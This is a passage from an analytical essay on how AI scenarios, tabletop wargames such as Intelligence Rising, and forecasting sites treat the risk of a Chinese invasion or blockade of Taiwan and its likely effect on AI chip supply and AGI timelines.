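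That is a sensible way to shorten a list, but policymakers also need to know why AI stalls. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, developers run out of good training data and investors lose interest. A government would need very different plans if AI stalled because Taiwan was under blockade.

A larger problem is that one of CFG's filters discards as unrealistic any combination in which the United States and China race for AI dominance but AI can't yet automate research. CFG reasons that governments wouldn't make AI a security priority without rapid progress. Yet CFG also writes that a Taiwan disruption could slow the growth of compute and make an arms race more likely. An early invasion could therefore produce the combination that CFG discards, with two hostile governments desperate for better AI and neither having enough chips to automate research.

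CFG considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to prepare for all of them. The two endings out of ten that include an attack on Taiwan therefore don't imply a 20% chance of one. CFG's first drafts assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. It added the more peaceful ending after consulting outside experts.

### Anthropic and the case for varying one factor

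Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028. American models lead Chinese ones by 12 to 24 months in its first scenario and by only a few months in its second. The difference depends mainly on how strictly the United States enforces export controls, whether it acts to stop Chinese companies from copying American models through their outputs, and how quickly it promotes American AI at home and abroad.

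Anthropic mentions Taiwan only in a list of democracies whose companies helped create advanced chips. It doesn't treat Taiwan's chip supply as a variable or say that it assumes peace, but both of its scenarios depend on that supply. In the first, the American lead grows as the United States and its allies add chipmaking capacity. In the second, Chinese companies get around export controls to use chips made mostly by TSMC.

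This omission is defensible because a policy's effects are easier to see when scenarios change one thing at a time. At a hazard rate of 3% a year, the chance of a Taiwan conflict between May 2026 and the end of 2028 is about 8%. If that risk is the same in both scenarios, leaving it out probably won't change which policy looks better, but it will make both futures look more certain than they are.

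The defence fails if the policy changes the risk of war. Anthropic wants to close the remaining routes by which Chinese companies get Taiwan's chips. China would then have less to lose from an attack, as in CFG's story. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that export controls and rapid American progress could convince China's leaders that they are falling too far behind, and that they might then look for ways to slow American AI. It cautions that it is unclear whether Xi and other top leaders think AGI is close.

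Anthropic makes the opposite prediction. It expects an overwhelming American lead in AI to be "a powerful deterrent to aggression", and thinks a close race would be destabilising. Either side could be right, since a large lead might convince China that an attack would fail or that it has no time left to wait. The risk by the end of 2028 would rise from about 8% to about 15% if tighter controls doubled the hazard rate, and fall to about 4% if they halved it. That effect is large enough to include when comparing the arguments for and against the controls, though it doesn't settle whether they are a good idea.

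A conflict also wouldn't necessarily destroy the American advantage. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that, with stronger controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The post on Taiwan war timelines points out that China would lose its supply of foreign chips too, because the United States would almost certainly stop selling to it and crack down on smuggling. The greater threat to Anthropic's first scenario may be a settlement in which the United States agrees to loosen export controls to end a blockade. Such a settlement would move the world towards the second scenario even if American policymakers had followed all of Anthropic's advice.

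### AI as a reason to attack sooner

In each of these stories that includes an attack, the country that fears losing the AI race escalates. China invades in the "Optimistic" timeline because it lacks compute, and in CFG's endings it acts because the United States is close to superhuman AI. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the United States is falling behind, and its sabotage provokes the blockade. *AI 2027* follows the same logic, although its Chinese hawks never get their way. If these scenarios are right, Anthropic's preferred scenario could be the more dangerous one, because it leaves China furthest behind.

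Both scenarios imply that China would probably have invaded without an AI race, only slightly later. In the "Optimistic" timeline, China brings its plans forward by a year or two, and in CFG it acts in August 2028 instead of 2029.

CFG doesn't apply this idea to its other scenarios. "Diplomacy" and "Take-off" continue past 2029 without an invasion, even though China's reasons for planning one in "Arms race" presumably existed before the race became serious. The closest they come to conflict is in one "Diplomacy" ending, where American officials think AI weapons could soon give one side a decisive advantage in a war over Taiwan. CFG could reply that each scenario has its own assumptions, but a government that tests its policies against all ten endings will encounter a Taiwan war only as part of an AI arms race. It won't learn how those policies would work if China invaded while AI was progressing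 slowly, or while the US and China were cooperating on AI safety.

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* considers a war with a different origin, in which fighting over Taiwan joins the conflicts over Ukraine and Iran. People discussing the post thought that China would go to war immediately if Taiwan formally declared independence, even if the Chinese military was not fully ready. Such a war would not depend on Beijing's views about AGI and could start just as easily if AI progress had stalled.

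How often scenario writers blame AI for a war is weak evidence about what would cause one, because people who write about the future of AI naturally choose events that affect it or result from it. The scenarios also aren't independent of one another. The "Optimistic" timeline is a reply to *AI 2027*, which probably shares an author with *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. CFG consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland and used *AI 2027*'s compute forecast as an upper bound for its own.

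In the invasion and blockade scenarios, AI mostly brings the conflict closer, but it could also make war less likely. Bayesian Investor's *An Optimistic Scenario for Taiwan* (2025) imagines governments that take advice from AI, and gives a 25% chance that China and Taiwan reach a negotiated agreement without casualties. The author admits this is probably too optimistic, because it requires more wisdom than American and Chinese leaders have recently shown. The alternatives include a war in which the United States helps Taiwan little more than it has helped Ukraine, and American military action against a Chinese blockade. The present standoff could also continue, so the remaining 75% isn't a probability of war.

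## Intelligence Rising: what players do about Taiwan

In a tabletop exercise, whoever plays China decides whether to attack Taiwan, and the other players can bargain, threaten or retaliate, whereas a scenario writer makes that decision alone. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), who run a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising, report in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that in around a third of their most recent games, China invaded Taiwan mainly because it wanted compute. The AI Futures Project says only that Taiwan "sometimes" gets invaded in its own exercises.

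### How the game works

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began the game in 2017 as free-form role-play and gave it a fixed structure in 2019. They wanted to explore plausible futures for AI and make players more aware of its catastrophic risks. Most players are American or European, and many already know something about AI safety.

Two of the four teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, and in it a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, and decides which AI research to pursue. The teams commit to their choices without seeing each other's, and a facilitator then works out all the results together.

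AI research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team must make before it can attempt others. The teams race to develop radically transformative AI, which players tend to expect will give the first country to get it a decisive advantage. Each team also has a budget and scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power, which help the facilitator decide how well an action works. Dice rolls determine some events, including the American elections held every second turn. A separate score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

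The game originally counted chips towards a team's AI research capacity, along with researchers and data, so a team that lost its chips could in principle recover by recruiting more researchers. This was a poor model of losing TSMC, and the facilitators added a separate mechanism for compute after a participant asked for one.

The published findings cover 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. A specialist in eliciting expert judgement led the game's three senior facilitators through a structured discussion of which storylines kept recurring, what policymakers should learn from them, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' own views. The evidence on Taiwan is therefore the facilitators' account of what players did.

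### What happens when China attacks

In these invasions, the Chinese military takes control of TSMC's plants. American and other Western AI companies are set back significantly, because they can get chips only from plants outside Taiwan. China can gain compute if it manages to restart production.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe a blockade in which China stops Taiwan's chip exports and AI research at American companies slows down. The United States responds in a way that reduces global stability, although the two sides contain the escalation. Across the games, chip supply disruptions tend to slow AI progress rather than stop it.

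That makes sense, since existing chips keep working. But the game measures research in abstract points and time in two-year turns, so a forecaster can't easily convert "slower" into months.

The games may understate the damage an invasion would do to Western companies. In the games, TSMC's production in Arizona started in 2026 or 2027, which the facilitators worried was too early. The first Arizona fab did start production by then, but as long as its chips go back to Taiwan for packaging, an invasion would cut them off too.

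If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that the fabs would stop even after a bloodless takeover, China's gains in the game may be too large. Players who expect to capture working fabs have a reason to invade that China's real leaders might not have.

The games also differ from *AI 2027* on whether the United States would pool its remaining chips. American governments in Intelligence Rising very rarely use the Defense Production Act, apparently because the AI companies have become too powerful by the time it would matter, though a war might overcome the companies' resistance.

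Running the games made the facilitators considerably more worried about a war caused by AI. They particularly fear that a country losing the race will attack just before its rival deploys radically transformative AI. Data centres would then be a more useful target than Taiwan, as in the last months of *AI 2027*.

### Why players may attack more readily than governments

Because the game is about an AI race, players naturally treat AI as the world's most important issue. A real Chinese government also has to think about its economy, its hold on power and its claim to Taiwan. According to Lawfare, political considerations will probably remain the main influence on China's decisions about the island, even though AI could give China another reason to act.

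Beliefs about AI can strongly affect how aggressively people play. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about AI's dangers were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

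Players in Intelligence Rising seem to put winning the race ahead of their concerns about safety. In almost every game, facilitators gave teams the option of delaying radically transformative AI. No team ever did so because of an imminent safety problem, although many players understood the risks. Given this, it's not surprising that people playing China will invade Taiwan for chips.

The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected, so that players would take rapid change seriously. This makes the race more urgent and an attack more tempting. The designers have since found that the accelerated schedule was closer to reality than their original expectations, so the game's fast pace is a weaker objection than it was in 2020.

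The rules could also encourage attacks. Each team gets only two policy actions for every two years, and an invasion apparently uses one, the same as a subsidy for chipmakers. The facilitator can make the invasion fail or reduce global stability, but players don't risk losing family in the war or being overthrown.

Few of the people playing China are Chinese. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies, but doubt that confident play is necessarily accurate. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), which describes a Taiwan wargame, warns that Americans playing China may attribute their own way of thinking to Chinese leaders.

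In that wargame, a human team and an AI system each played America's National Security Council. The China team backed down against one of them, but against the other it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. Because the result changed with the opponent, it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

The facilitators also have a lot of influence over the result. They decide whether an invasion succeeds and how much compute each side loses, and the senior facilitators later report what the games showed. A facilitator who expects a war over chips could easily make such a war more rewarding without meaning to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about many of the game's weaknesses, but an account from an outside observer with a record of every turn would be more convincing.

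### From a third of games to a probability

Suppose the games perfectly predict what happens in a world where neither government has enough chips and both believe that the first to build radically transformative AI will dominate the other. In that world, the chance that China invades Taiwan for compute is one in three.

A forecaster might think the real world has a 40% chance of becoming like this during the period the game covers. If China wouldn't invade for compute in any other world, the probability of such an invasion is 40% of one-third, or about 13%. The forecaster might also think real leaders are only half as willing to attack as the people who play them, which would lower the probability to about 7%.

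The 40% and the half are illustrative. Someone who was certain the AI race already looks like the game, but still halved the probability, would get 17%. Both forecasters could accept everything the facilitators say about the games. They would still have to add the risk of wars that start for other reasons, so their total probability of war might be above or below one-third.

A five-turn game would cover ten years, and a one-in-three chance of invasion over ten years is a hazard rate of about 4% a year. That is close to the 3% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders derived from superforecasters, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the superforecasters' figure covers deadly conflicts with any cause, while the facilitators counted invasions in which compute was the main reason. Using 33% as the chance of an invasion in the next two or three years would assume a much higher hazard rate than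 the game implies.

The sample is also small. If the "most recent" games were the last 12, a third of them would be four, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 10% to 65%. That interval assumes the games are independent, but they aren't fully independent because they share rules and facilitators, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The frequency is better evidence of what people find plausible than of how likely an invasion is. Players can choose any policy, so a third of games is enough to show that invading Taiwan for its chips is an obvious move to many well-informed Westerners. That gives scenario writers, and forecasters who have left Taiwan out entirely, reason to consider such an invasion, but forecasters will need other evidence to estimate its probability.

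### Other exercises

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run far more AI games, reporting hundreds of simulations, but the published results from its "Day After AGI" series are not very informative about Taiwan. Participants advise the American president during a crisis the designers wrote in advance. Nobody plays China, so an attack on Taiwan can happen only if the designers include it.

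In the exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, American intelligence agencies report that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help. RAND ran this exercise six times, and none of the main findings concerns Taiwan.

Participants discussed what was holding American AI companies back and often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. They also suggested giving the companies access to private or classified data. These measures could speed up AI in peacetime, but wouldn't replace the chips lost in a blockade. Adding a third turn in which Taiwan's exports stop could be a fairly easy way to test this.

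Other reports in the same series cover different crises. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a robot insurgency scenario, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Neither crisis requires players to decide whether to attack Taiwan. Girven, who works on the series, describes its aim as "not prediction but preparedness", which seems right.

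Military wargames cover Taiwan in more detail, but many of them also fix in advance whether China attacks. According to War on the Rocks, most American designers who want a game to include a war between the United States and China start it with a Chinese attack on American forces. The Schar Strategic Gaming Project designed its 2026 simulation to progress from a quarantine to a direct attack. RealClearWorld's *A Wargame To Take Taiwan, From China’s Perspective* (2025) describes how 25 experts met at Syracuse University in August 2025 to plan an invasion from Beijing's point of view. Their task was to work out how China could succeed, so their plan is not evidence that China will attack.

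CSIS's *Report Launch* describes wargames about a Chinese blockade. In some of the games, players were free to choose their own level of escalation. Some teams fought at a high level of violence, while others found a way out of the conflict.

| Exercise | Who decides whether China acts against Taiwan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Players | Invasion for compute in about a third of recent games |
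| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | Designers | No main finding about Taiwan |
| Blockade games (CSIS) | Designers start the blockade; players choose the escalation in some games | Varies from heavy fighting to a way out |
| 2026 simulation (Schar Strategic Gaming Project) | Designers | Progresses from quarantine to direct attack |

The CSIS games also model the consequences of a blockade in much more detail than Intelligence Rising does. For each week of the blockade, the organisers calculate how many ships are available, how many get through, and how their cargo affects Taiwan's energy production, and then the players make their next decisions. In Intelligence Rising, Taiwan could run out of gas, lose its chip production and start to recover within a single turn. An AI game that borrowed the weekly calculations could estimate how many chips would be lost in different kinds of conflict,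 even if the players' choices provided little evidence about the chance of war.

Organisers could also use games to test what makes an attack more or less likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention policy games that compare how people decide under different conditions. Half of the games could assume today's dependence on Taiwan, and half could assume plenty of chip and packaging plants elsewhere. If players invaded much less often when there were plants elsewhere, that would suggest that building them reduces the temptation to attack, even if neither invasion rate was a good forecast.

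Such an experiment would need about 100 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one-third to one-sixth. At the typical length of an Intelligence Rising game, that would take around 900 hours of play.

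## Metaculus and Manifold: odds of war and AI questions conditioned on it

Users of forecasting sites estimate the probability of war directly, and the sites score their forecasts. In April 2026, traders on Manifold, one such site, put the chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 35%. An annual risk of 3%, the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took from superforecasters, would imply only about 11% over the same period.

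These sites also have popular questions about when AGI will arrive. In principle, the sites could show how much a war would change the date, but very few people have forecast that.

### The latest odds of an invasion

Metaculus users enter probabilities rather than placing bets, and the site combines these into one forecast. Its main question on the subject, casens's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022), had 886 forecasters in November 2025, and they gave a 10% chance of an invasion by 2028. Here "by 2028" means before 2028 begins, since Metaculus settled the 2025 option on 1 January 2025.

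In mid-2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance of war over Taiwan by 2028, 30% by 2030 and 41% by 2035. The odds should fall a little as a deadline gets closer, but if the monthly risk had stayed constant, the 20% would have dropped only to about 17% by November. It fell further, so the forecasters had evidently become less worried about the next two years. Their odds for 2030 and 2035 may also have fallen since mid-2025.

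Metaculus users can also list "key factors" behind a forecast and vote on them. The top three for an invasion are China's new landing barges, Xi Jinping's re-election as party leader and Taiwanese politics. AI is not among them, although compute was the main motive for many of the invasions in Intelligence Rising.

The 35% comes from Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, where about 1,000 people have traded with play money. The market uses the Metaculus rule, which requires China to send at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under its control. One commenter quotes a 2025 estimate from Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes. The team gave a 43% chance that China would attempt an invasion by 2030, with individual estimates ranging from 20% to 70%.

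In January 2026, Polymarket traders, who bet real money, put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2026 at 13%, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026). By May it was 7%, and they had traded nearly $26 million, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). These percentages come from contract prices. A contract that costs 7 cents and pays $1 if China invades implies a probability of about 7%. Both articles wrongly describe the figures as the share of bettors who expect an invasion.

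A second Polymarket contract, for an invasion by the end of 2027, stood at 15.5% in June 2026, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). This is probably a little too high. If Polymarket pays no interest on the contract, a trader who is certain that China won't invade, but could earn 4% a year elsewhere, should pay only about 94 cents for a bet against an invasion that pays $1 a year and a half later. Correcting for this lowers the 15.5% to about 10%, the same as the Metaculus forecast for that deadline.

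### Blockades and shorter deadlines

Forecasters think a blockade is more likely than an invasion. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade by 2030 and 70% by 2035. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a Swedish Institute of International Affairs review of forecasts, also describes some form of blockade as the most likely way for China to use force.

Metaculus' blockade odds deserve less trust than its invasion odds because only 90 people had contributed to the blockade forecast. The blockade odds also look out of date. Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) gave odds of 40% for 2030 in January 2025, and these hadn't fallen ten peaceful months later. Over the same period, the odds for 2035 rose from 60% to 70%.

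The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting project, gives a much lower estimate for a much shorter period. Its *Forecasted Questions* reports a consensus in November 2025 of a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. Those six months have passed without an attack.

The table converts all these odds to constant hazard rates, without the correction for interest.

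| Forecasters | Event | Date of forecast | Deadline | Probability | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion | November 2025 | End of 2027 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion | Mid-2025 | End of 2029 | 30% | 8% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion | Mid-2025 | End of 2034 | 41% | 5% |
| Manifold | Full-scale invasion | April 2026 | End of 2029 | 35% | 11% |
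| Polymarket | Invasion | May 2026 | End of 2026 | 7% | 11% |
| Polymarket | Invasion | June 2026 | End of 2027 | 15.5% | 10% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade | November 2025 | End of 2029 | 40% | 12% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade | November 2025 | End of 2034 | 70% | 12% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack | November 2025 | May 2026 | 1% | 2% |

Most of these rates are well above 3% a year, so a forecaster who uses 3% for an invasion is more optimistic than most of these crowds. Using 3% for any interruption of chip exports is much more optimistic. The exception is the RAND crowd, which gave 2% for the broadest set of events in the table.

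The RAND and Metaculus forecasters could both be right if a blockade is very unlikely at first and much more likely later. A hazard rate makes forecasts with different deadlines easier to compare, but it treats the risk as constant over time, and American officials don't expect it to be.

### What American officials expect

Late in 2025 the Pentagon reported that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. But in their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders have no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agencies believe Chinese officials know an amphibious invasion would carry "a high risk of failure".

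Current and former officials have since gone further, telling Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, in a 1 October report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*. An anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. One official expects 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row.

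The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an independent body that reports to Congress, is more worried about the near future. In November 2026 it said that the next 24 months could be decisive and that the risk of a quarantine or blockade was growing, according to 聯合新聞網's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026). This is compatible with the intelligence agencies' reassurance, which was about invasion.

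None of these officials gives a probability, so their views can't confirm or refute any number in the table. But they suggest that the risk of invasion will be higher in 2028 and 2029 than in 2027, and the forecasting sites' odds fit that pattern. If the chance of an invasion is 10% before 2028 and 35% before 2030, the risk after a peaceful 2027 would be about 15% in each of the next two years. This calculation combines forecasts from two different crowds at different times, so the exact figure means little, but it shows how a forecaster could agree with the officials about 2027 and still find Manifold's 35% plausible.

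### What counts as a war

The definitions of an invasion are harder to reconcile than the deadlines. Polymarket's rule for 2026, as given in Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*, covers any military offensive intended to take control of territory that Taiwan governs, including small inhabited islands. An attempt to seize Kinmen, an island a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, would count on Polymarket, but it wouldn't count on Metaculus unless China also landed troops on the main island.

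These rules often fail to match what matters to an AI forecaster, which is whether chips can leave Taiwan.

| Chinese action | Effect on chip exports | Polymarket, 2026 | Metaculus and Manifold, invasion | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes Kinmen only | Probably small | Yes | No | No |
| Closes Taiwan's ports and airspace | Exports stop | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Destroys fabs with missiles, without landing | Production stops for years | Unclear | No | Yes |
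| Lands thousands of troops on the main island | Production probably stops | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One Manifold trader complained that uncertainty about whether a blockade would count made it hard to work out a fair price. A blockade alone doesn't seem to count under the Metaculus rule, but traders who misunderstood the rule may have pushed the price up.

How a blockade question resolves may not reflect the effect on Taiwan's trade. Manifold's *China blockades Taiwan in 2025?* required physical enforcement at sea, though a failed attempt would have counted. One user asked how it would resolve if China announced an exclusion zone and civilian ships stayed away before it had stopped any. That could cut off Taiwan's fuel without meeting a strict definition of a blockade. A blockade that American escorts quickly broke would count even if every chip left on time by air.

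Forecasters can't add the odds of an invasion to the odds of a blockade to get the chance of any Taiwan conflict, because China would probably do both at once. With a 30% chance of an invasion before 2030 and a 40% chance of a blockade, the chance of at least one is 40% if every invasion comes with a blockade and 70% if the two never overlap. The overlap is probably large, so a figure near 40% is more plausible, provided the blockade odds are right.

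### When Metaculus expects AGI

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one is about the first "weakly general" AI, which has to pass several tests but doesn't need a robot body. The harder one is about the first general AI. According to a copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, this system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, assemble a complicated model car, average at least 90% on a broad exam, and do well on a test of programming problems.

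| Milestone | Median in October 2025 | Median in June 2026 | Median in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 2027 | June 2028 | August 2028 |
| General AI | June 2033 | February 2033 | October 2032 |

Metaculus's forecasts of when general AI will arrive are very uncertain. In June 2026, the range was November 2026 to March 2032 for weakly general AI and March 2029 to June 2041 for general AI. These ranges appear to cover only the middle half of each distribution.

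Neither question excludes a war, so forecasters are supposed to include that risk, and the medians are in principle all-things-considered forecasts, unlike the AI Futures Project's. But forecasters don't have to explain their distributions, so nobody can tell how much weight they gave to a war over Taiwan. By Metaculus's own odds, a blockade is more likely than not to start before the median date for general AI, which makes the risk hard to ignore. However, the blockade odds come from 90 people and the general AI date from about 1,900, most of whom may never have looked at the blockade question.

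### Would a war shorten AI timelines?

Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* was created to compare the damage a war would do to the chip industry with the boost from massive military research. In December 2025, traders put the chance that a war would bring AI forward at 18%.

That agrees with the common view that a war would slow AI down, but it adds very little evidence. Apparently only 15 people had traded, for a total of 627 mana. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana, so one newcomer could have bet more than all of them combined.

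The market's resolution criteria are also unclear. If war starts before Metaculus's general AI question resolves, the creator will use that question, presumably by checking whether its median moves earlier or later. If general AI arrives before the war, the creator will find "some other measure". If there is no war, the market resolves N/A and traders get their mana back. The market closes in 2070.

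The Metaculus median is a poor measure of a war's effect because it moves so much even without one. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median for general AI moved eight months earlier and the median for weakly general AI moved ten months later. Updates made for other reasons could easily hide a delay of about four months, the estimate for a mid-2026 chip freeze on *AI 2027*'s assumptions.

A trader commenting on the market raised the more basic objection that nobody can observe the counterfactual. If there is a war, forecasters will see when AGI arrives, but they will still have to guess when it would have arrived in peacetime.

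### The "key factor" that points the wrong way

Metaculus users appear at first to disagree with Manifold's traders. In February 2026, "China starts a war with Taiwan" had 83 votes on Metaculus as a key factor for general AI, more than any other factor shown. Its label was "Earlier", which seems to mean that a war would bring AGI forward.

The labels on the other factors suggest that this is a mistake:

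| Key factor | Label | Votes | More plausible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China starts a war with Taiwan | Earlier | 83 | Later |
| Strong American regulation of AI companies | Earlier | 50 | Later |
| AI companies lose funding because a bubble bursts | Earlier | 14 | Later |
| AI agents reliably complete more than 50 steps | Later | 8 | Earlier |
| Someone solves the problem of aligning AI with human aims | Later | 8 | Earlier |
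| AI applies its knowledge to unfamiliar situations | Later | 0 | Earlier |

The simplest explanation for these labels is that they are backwards, perhaps because of how Metaculus displays the votes. As written, they imply that AGI will come sooner if AI companies run out of money and later if AI gets better at unfamiliar tasks, which is very hard to believe. It's possible to invent a reason for any one label, such as that a war could lead governments to spend more on AI, but not a believable one for all of them. Two other factors on the list, about safety policy and delays in building infrastructure, are too ambiguous to test whether the labels are backwards.

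The easier question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has the same pattern. In October 2025, its key factors included a Taiwan war, labeled "Earlier" with 27 votes, and long-term contracts for compute, labeled "later". Another key factor, with 22 votes, was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, apparently a joke about Hitler, who was rejected by one.

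If the labels are backwards, the voters agree with Manifold's traders that a war would delay AGI. But they voted only on the direction and importance of the effect, and gave no estimate of how long the delay would be. Given the joke's popularity, even the number of votes is weak evidence of how seriously forecasters take the risk. The "Earlier" label is not reliable evidence that a war would speed up AI.

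### Why a conditional question can't measure the war's effect

A better-designed site might ask two conditional questions about AGI, one assuming an invasion and one assuming no invasion. The difference between the two forecasts would be the effect of the war only if war were equally likely in worlds with fast and slow AI progress.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely futures, half have fast AI progress and half have slow progress. Fast progress frightens China's leaders, so the chance of war is 30% in the fast futures and 10% in the slow ones. In both, a war takes 20 percentage points off the chance of AGI by 2035.

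| AI progress | Futures with war | AGI by 2035 | Futures without war | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 150 | 105 (70%) | 350 | 315 (90%) |
| Slow | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 135 (30%) |
| All | 200 | 110 (55%) | 800 | 450 (56%) |

Perfect forecasters would give AGI a 55% chance if there is a war and a 56% chance if there isn't. A reader would conclude that the war hardly matters, even though it lowers the chance of AGI by 20 percentage points in every future where it happens. The conditional forecasts don't show this effect because three-quarters of the wars happen in futures where AI was already progressing fast.

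The bias can also go the other way, especially if the condition is a war before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI is equally likely to take 3 years or 18 years, and war has a hazard rate of 3% a year and no effect on AI. War then comes first in about 9% of the fast cases and 42% of the slow ones, because slow progress leaves more time for it. The average wait for AGI is about 15 years when war comes first and about 9 years otherwise. A careless reader would think the war had delayed AGI by six years.

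A fixed deadline for the war, such as 2030, reduces this second problem but doesn't remove the first. Forecasters could reduce both by comparing futures in which AI had reached the same level when the war began. But the question would then need a condition such as "if China invades in 2029 and the best AI by then has a time horizon of one month", and almost nobody would have a reason to forecast something so specific.

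A pair of conditional forecasts on Metaculus shows how large the difference between correlation and effect can be. In June 2026, *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* gave a 10% chance of an invasion if China disavows force and 41% if it doesn't. A Chinese government willing to give up its threat publicly would probably already be much less interested in an invasion, so persuading Beijing to sign a statement wouldn't necessarily remove three-quarters of the risk. The pair is useful for predicting what other countries could infer about China's intentions from such a statement, but it had only 19 forecasters.

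### Why so few people forecast these questions

Traders have little to gain from correcting a conditional market. Suppose someone thinks the 18% price on Manifold's war-and-timelines question should be 10%. Betting "no" costs 82 mana for a contract worth 90 on average if the war happens, an expected profit of about 10%. If the chance of war is 35%, the market will probably be voided and the stake returned, which cuts the expected profit to about 3%, and the trader might wait decades for it.

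Metaculus' *What will be the value of the Taiwan Stock Index (TAIEX)* (2025) is a pair of forecasts for Taiwan's stock market at the end of 2026, one of which counts only if China invaded by 2026. China didn't, so that forecast is already void and nobody can check its accuracy. Forecasters who expected this had little reason to work hard on it.

Even if war breaks out, AGI may take another ten years. In the meantime, forecasters lose interest, change accounts or forget to update, and a site may close before it can settle the question. Even busy markets on the war itself can have this problem. Polymarket's contract for the end of 2026 attracted almost 30 times as much trading as the one for the end of 2027, though the later date is more useful for most AI forecasts.

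### A question about compute instead of AGI

Conditional questions would be more useful if their outcomes followed more directly from the war. In 2023, for example, forecasters proposed a question about how much less computing power for AI training a dollar would buy if China invaded Taiwan than if it did not. They proposed considering invasions in 2025, 2028 and 2032, and measuring the loss one, two, five and ten years after each.

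This has a big advantage over a question about AGI because the first answers would arrive within a year or two of the war. It would also avoid arguments about whether an AI is general enough to count, and a modeller could put the answer directly into a compute projection.

The wording still compares the result with a world that nobody can observe. A site could fix that by asking a pair of conditional questions about compute per dollar. Each forecast could then be scored, but the gap between the two forecasts could still reflect other differences between the two worlds. This bias would probably be smaller than for AGI, because a war that cut off most of the world's AI chips would affect their price far more than most other events.

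The amount of compute AI developers have also depends on spending, which compute per dollar leaves out. If a war halved the compute a dollar buys and governments doubled their spending, developers could have as much as before. Extra spending can't make up for the loss on a large scale while almost no new chips are available, but it could five or ten years later, once other countries have built new fabs. The number of new AI chips delivered in the first year after an invasion would be a better target for forecasts, because it would isolate the loss of supply and a research group such as Epoch AI could estimate it from company revenues and shipments.

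The same 2023 list includes questions about TSMC's share of the chips used in AI research and the number of fabs it will own outside Taiwan. These questions don't depend on a war, so they would resolve on schedule and attract more forecasters. Their answers would indicate how much supply a war could remove. Forecasters would then only need to estimate, separately, the chance of war and how losing that supply would affect AI research.

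## Published estimates of how long a war would delay AI

Published estimates of how much a war over Taiwan would delay AI range from almost nothing to more than a decade. Most are only a sentence or two long. Some estimate only how long chipmakers elsewhere would need to match TSMC, or how long the world's chip production would take to recover. A forecaster has to convert those times into a delay to AI, which depends on how much AI can improve without new chips.

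### Twenty months or fifteen years

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a figure nine times as long, that the world's chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

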